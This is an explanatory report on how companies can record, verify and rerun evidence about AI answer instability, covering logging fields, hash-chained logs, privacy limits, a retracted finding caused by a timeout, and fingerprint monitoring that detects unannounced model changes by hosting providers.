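Only 90% of the assistant's answers were correct. The 95% applies to the answers that passed the filter, and the statement leaves out the fifth of answers that did not. Using "guarantees" also presents an estimate from one month as a promise about every future workload. If 30% of the answers were wrong, 16.8% of those the same flag let through would be wrong.

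## Recording the evidence so that someone else can check it

To check an auditor's statement that 40 of 805 accepted answers were wrong, readers need the requests, answers, scores and grades, and enough detail about the system to know what produced them. The company has to save most of this when the model answers, because nobody can reconstruct it later.

### What to record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published its guidance *Best Practice* in July 2026. The network asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, including those of any model used as a grader, and to record the model version, provider, code version and all settings. The guidance is a useful starting point, but it mainly covers tests of what models can do, so records of instability signals need some extra fields.

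| Field | What to save | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The exact text sent, including system instructions, earlier messages and retrieved documents | That the answers respond to the stated question |
| System | Model name requested and returned, version identifier, provider | Which system the finding covers |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, other sampling limits, token limit, reasoning effort, number of answers | Stability "under stated settings" |
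| Software and hardware | Serving program, number format, type of GPU, or "unknown" | Repeatability |
| Answers | Every raw answer, refusal, error, timeout and retry, in order | Agreement rate and coverage |
| Token probabilities | Log probabilities as returned, how many per step, and whether they reflect the temperature | Entropy, surprisal and gap |
| Grouping | Grouping model and version, matching rule, resulting groups | Semantic entropy |
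| Scoring | Code version, formula, treatment of ties, repeats and exclusions | The signal's value |
| Grades | Reference answer, grade, who or what graded it, and the grading instructions | Correctness |
| Decision | Threshold, the date the company fixed it, and whether each answer passed | Selective risk |
| Time | Start time and duration of every request | The period the finding covers |

The request field has to include whatever the company's software adds to the user's question. In Alam's test on financing documents, answers were much less stable when the excerpt supplied with the question did not state the answer. Someone who saw only the question could not have explained the difference.

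Many customers will have to write "unknown" for the hardware, which is better than leaving a blank that could also mean somebody forgot to fill it in. According to the Network's guidance, two providers can also serve the same model with different context lengths or levels of quantization (storing the model's numbers with fewer digits), and these differences can change what the model can do.

Log probabilities are most useful in their original form, because rescaling the returned probabilities to sum to 1 hides how much probability is missing. If a service returns only 0.7 for "June" and 0.2 for "December", the remaining 0.1 could belong to one token or be spread across 100,000, so the entropy is between 0.80 and 1.95 nats.

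### A manifest and a call log

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) presents a working design for such a record. Their tool uses language models to draft hazard analyses, which list the ways a system such as an automatic brake could cause harm. The tool saves two files describing each run.

The run manifest contains the versions of the tool and its code, the model name, the temperature, the seed and the exact command that started the run. It also contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the system description and of the principles the model had to follow. The call log has one line for each request to the model, with the time, the step, the settings, the hashes and lengths of the prompt and response, the duration and any error. The log includes the full text of prompts and responses only if the user asks for it.

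A company that measures instability could copy this design, but it would have to add fields to the published list for log probabilities, the model name returned with a response, and the host that answered. The host matters because the tool sends its requests through OpenRouter, which may pass them to different hosts.

Saving a hash of each response lets a reviewer check whether repeated runs produced identical text, which matching summary numbers can't establish. Tetteh and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash three times on each of three systems, with different seeds at temperature 0, and described it as exactly reproducible. For an infusion pump, the tool listed 120 unsafe control actions every time. But the software creates four slots for every control action, so this count can repeat whenever the model names the same number of control actions, even if the text differs. In a keyword scan of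 the pump analyses, the number of themes varied between runs (mean 2.3, standard deviation 0.6), so the texts can't have been identical. Comparing the response hashes would have shown this directly.

### What a matching hash shows

The tool uses SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same one. If an auditor hashes a stored answer and gets the number in the log, the answer matches, byte for byte, the text that was hashed for that log entry.

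The hashes don't prove what was sent and received, although Tetteh and colleagues describe them as a trail that does. Whoever runs the tool also writes the log, and could edit an answer, hash the new version and replace the line. A matching hash also doesn't show that the named model wrote the answer, that the log includes every request or that the answer is correct.

The company can make tampering easier to detect by including the previous line's hash in each log line and sending the latest hash to the auditor every day. If anyone later changes or deletes an old line, recomputing the hashes will no longer produce the one the auditor holds. To look for any requests that were never logged, the auditor can compare the number of logged requests and tokens with the provider's invoice.

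An auditor can't recompute most signals from hashes alone. Identical answers have identical hashes, so the auditor can count the distinct texts but can't group them by meaning. "June" and "It starts in June" would count as different answers.

### Prompts that contain private information

Companies have good reasons not to keep every prompt. Users may type in names, medical details or trade secrets, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Tetteh and colleagues made hashes the default because of this principle, called data minimization.

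A hash gives little protection when the text is easy to guess. If a logged answer is a date of birth, a computer can hash all the roughly 36,500 dates in a century in under a second and see which one matches. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret number, prevents this as long as the number stays secret.

Token logs can reveal private text, because the chosen tokens make up the model's answer. The company can delete the tokens and still calculate entropy from the probabilities alone. To calculate surprisal as well, it has to record which probability belonged to the chosen token.

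One workable compromise is for the company to keep the full text only for the random sample that people grade, with restricted access and a deletion date. For all other answers, it keeps the probabilities, the group sizes and keyed hashes. If it grades 1,000 of 100,000 answers, it stores the text of 1%. The auditor should control the random selection, since the company could otherwise keep the text of its best answers. The auditor also has to finish checking before the deletion date. After that, they can still recompute entropy from the stored numbers, but they can't regroup or regrade the answers.

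Auditors also have to decide who may see the record. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), suggests giving more detail to trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, than to the public. It also recommends holding back part of any test set, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores.

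### Recomputing, rerunning and repeating

A good record lets another person recompute the scores from the stored outputs, rerun the requests, or repeat the study with new questions. These checks support different claims, so anyone who describes results as "independently verified" should specify which check was done.

Recomputing a result tests the arithmetic and the code without access to the model, and the result should match exactly apart from rounding. It can also show how much a result depends on an unrecorded choice. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how consistently eight open models could extract the structure of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions. Some combinations of model and prompt had results from more than one round of testing, so Sarkar had to choose which to use. When the round with the larger time budget was preferred, 35 of 127 combinations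 (27.6%) gave the same set of parts in every run, compared with 26 (20.5%) when the earliest round was preferred. Both rules are reasonable, but the choice between them changed the results for four of the eight models.

A rerun tests whether the system still behaves as it did. The answers don't have to match exactly, so the checker should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. Suppose seven of ten recorded answers name June, but five of ten do in the rerun. By Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. If the counts were 70 of 100 and then 50 of 100, the figure would be below 1%, so something would probably have changed.

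A rerun overturned one of Tetteh and colleagues' own findings. In an early run with less controlled settings, the models identified all eight of the tool's governance principles only when the prompt contained the fullest instructions. In the rerun, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, they identified three with those instructions and six with no instructions. Even this reversal was partly noise, because the counts averaged 3.0 and 4.7 over three seeds.

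Repeating the study with new questions tests whether a finding holds beyond the original sample. The new team needs the rule for choosing questions and the grading instructions more than the old answers. It should also change as little else as possible. In Sarkar's main test, the prompts contained explicit labels for the models to copy, and average overlap between runs ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 depending on the model. A second test used 19 real prompts without labels, and average overlap fell to 0.22. But the second test also used mostly different models, so readers can't attribute the drop to the missing labels alone.

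### A finding that probably came from a timeout

Sarkar withdrew a claim, made in an earlier version of the study, that models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were "structurally" inaccessible. The one DeepSeek model in the main test had failed in all 27 logged attempts, but Sarkar later noticed that the testing program stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged any slower response as a connection failure. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can take longer than that. Five successful runs with a Zhipu model had also already contradicted the claim.

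The timeout is the most likely explanation, but Sarkar could not confirm it because the provider had since retired the models. In a later test of eleven available models on a single prompt, one model took 77.7 seconds to give a valid answer, which the original program would have discarded. Limits on answer length can cause the same kind of mistake. Eight of the eleven models returned invalid output when limited to 1,500 tokens but valid output when limited to 8,000.

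Dropped requests can also distort an instability signal. Suppose three of ten requests time out and the other seven requests all return "June". The agreement rate is 100% if the software excludes the failures, but it could have been as low as 70% if the missing answers had been other months. The failures are unlikely to be random, since slow answers may come from harder questions. A log should therefore include the original error message, the time taken and the limits in force. Before attributing the failures to the model, the engineer should try the same requests with more time and tokens.

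Sarkar's study also shows how quickly a rerun can become impossible. The measurements ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026, and on 15 July the provider withdrew four of the eight models, so nobody can now repeat the full study on that service. Sarkar could still reanalyze the study because the testing program had saved 293 raw outputs, but the program gained the option to save them only partway through, and one model in the main results has none. A company should save raw outputs from the first day and ask its vendor how long each model will remain available.

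Nobody could tell from the saved outputs which weights had produced them. Sarkar requested each model by name and could not verify that the service was running the published version. If the provider had updated a model under the same name during the tests, the effect would have looked like ordinary variation between runs.

### When a change in the system ends the evidence

Customers can watch for unannounced changes from outside. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, a system that needs only the text of a model's answers. They published it in March, and it works as follows:

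1. Send a fixed set of prompts to the service, several times each, for a total of 800 short requests.
2. Convert every answer into an embedding. Together, these embeddings form a fingerprint of the service.
3. Take a new fingerprint every few hours. For each prompt, measure how far the new answers are from those in the first fingerprint, and add up the distances.
4. Run a permutation test on the total, as Chauvin and colleagues do for log probabilities. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a total at least as large.
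5. Combine the p-values from successive fingerprints. When the combined evidence passes a set limit, log a change and use the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

The measure in step 3 is the energy distance. If X and X′ are two random answers from the old set, and Y and Y′ are two from the new set, it is:

energy distance = 2 × average distance(X, Y) − average distance(X, X′) − average distance(Y, Y′)

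The energy distance is zero if the two sets follow the same distribution. In the winter question, suppose any two different months are a distance of 1 apart, and the probabilities of "June", "December" and "July" change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. An old answer then differs from a new one 56% of the time, two old answers differ 46% of the time, and two new answers differ 58% of the time. The energy distance is 2 × 0.56 − 0.46 − 0.58 = 0.08.

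Step 5 is necessary because frequent testing produces false alarms. At six fingerprints a day, raising an alarm for every p-value below 5% would produce about two false alarms a week. Leshin and colleagues instead accumulate the evidence with a statistical method designed for repeated testing.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour and then changing one thing without adjusting the monitor. The system detected four changes on the next fingerprint: a switch from a Qwen to a Llama model, a newer Qwen version, a different serving program and a lower-precision copy of the same model. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each change triggered exactly one alarm. These results are encouraging, but the researchers give no false-alarm rate for long-term use, and the models named in their examples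 had at most 14 billion parameters.

The monitor also detected large differences between companies hosting the same open model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's service triggered an alarm, while the service run by the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none. In December, another host, Parasail, confirmed after an alarm that it had switched hardware providers because a machine had failed.

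A graded sample is evidence about the system that produced it. If the monitor detects a change in July, the error rate measured in June still applies to June's answers, but it no longer supports the company's threshold for later ones. The company has to grade a new sample before relying on that threshold again. The change may be harmless, since a new serving program can alter the wording of answers without making more of them wrong, but the company needs the new grades to know that.

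The valid period also ends before the alarm. At one fingerprint every four hours, 18 fingerprints take three days, so a company should treat the last few days before an alarm as doubtful. If nearly every fingerprint triggers an alarm, as with DeepInfra, no valid period is long enough to grade a sample. The company then has to find a steadier host, or spread its sample over several weeks and report an average across the service's changing behavior.

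The absence of alarms is weaker evidence, because a fixed set of general prompts could miss a change that affects only billing questions. Adding some of the company's own prompts would reduce this risk. Fingerprints offer limited help with Sarkar's question about weights. An engineer could run the published version of an open model and compare its fingerprint with the provider's. A close match would be reassuring, but a mismatch could be caused by the serving program or the number format rather than different weights.

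### What rules and official guidance ask for

Recent official guidance covers much of this record but not the signals themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators run several trials per question, justify the temperature, and note that outputs vary even at temperature 0. Its guidance doesn't mention entropy. It mentions measuring agreement between graders but not between repeated answers, although it lists majority voting as one way to combine those answers. The guidance has no legal force, and interpreting results is outside its scope.

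In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for choosing tests, running them and reporting the results, but doesn't mention entropy or agreement. Another NIST report, AI 800-3 by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), uses statistical models to separate the sources of variation in benchmark results. This helps auditors put error bars on an accuracy figure but doesn't help them decide whether to trust a single answer. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a third document, an August draft that offers organizations a four-stage method for building their own tests.

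The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Neither article mentions entropy or an agreement rate. The duties start on different dates for different kinds of system, and a company can find its date in the current text of the Act. The EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the Network's guidance, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate validity, both within the test and in real-world conditions, and reproducibility.

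A company that wants to use an instability signal as evidence has to write its own definition of the signal, including the formula, the temperature, the number of answers and the rule for grouping them.
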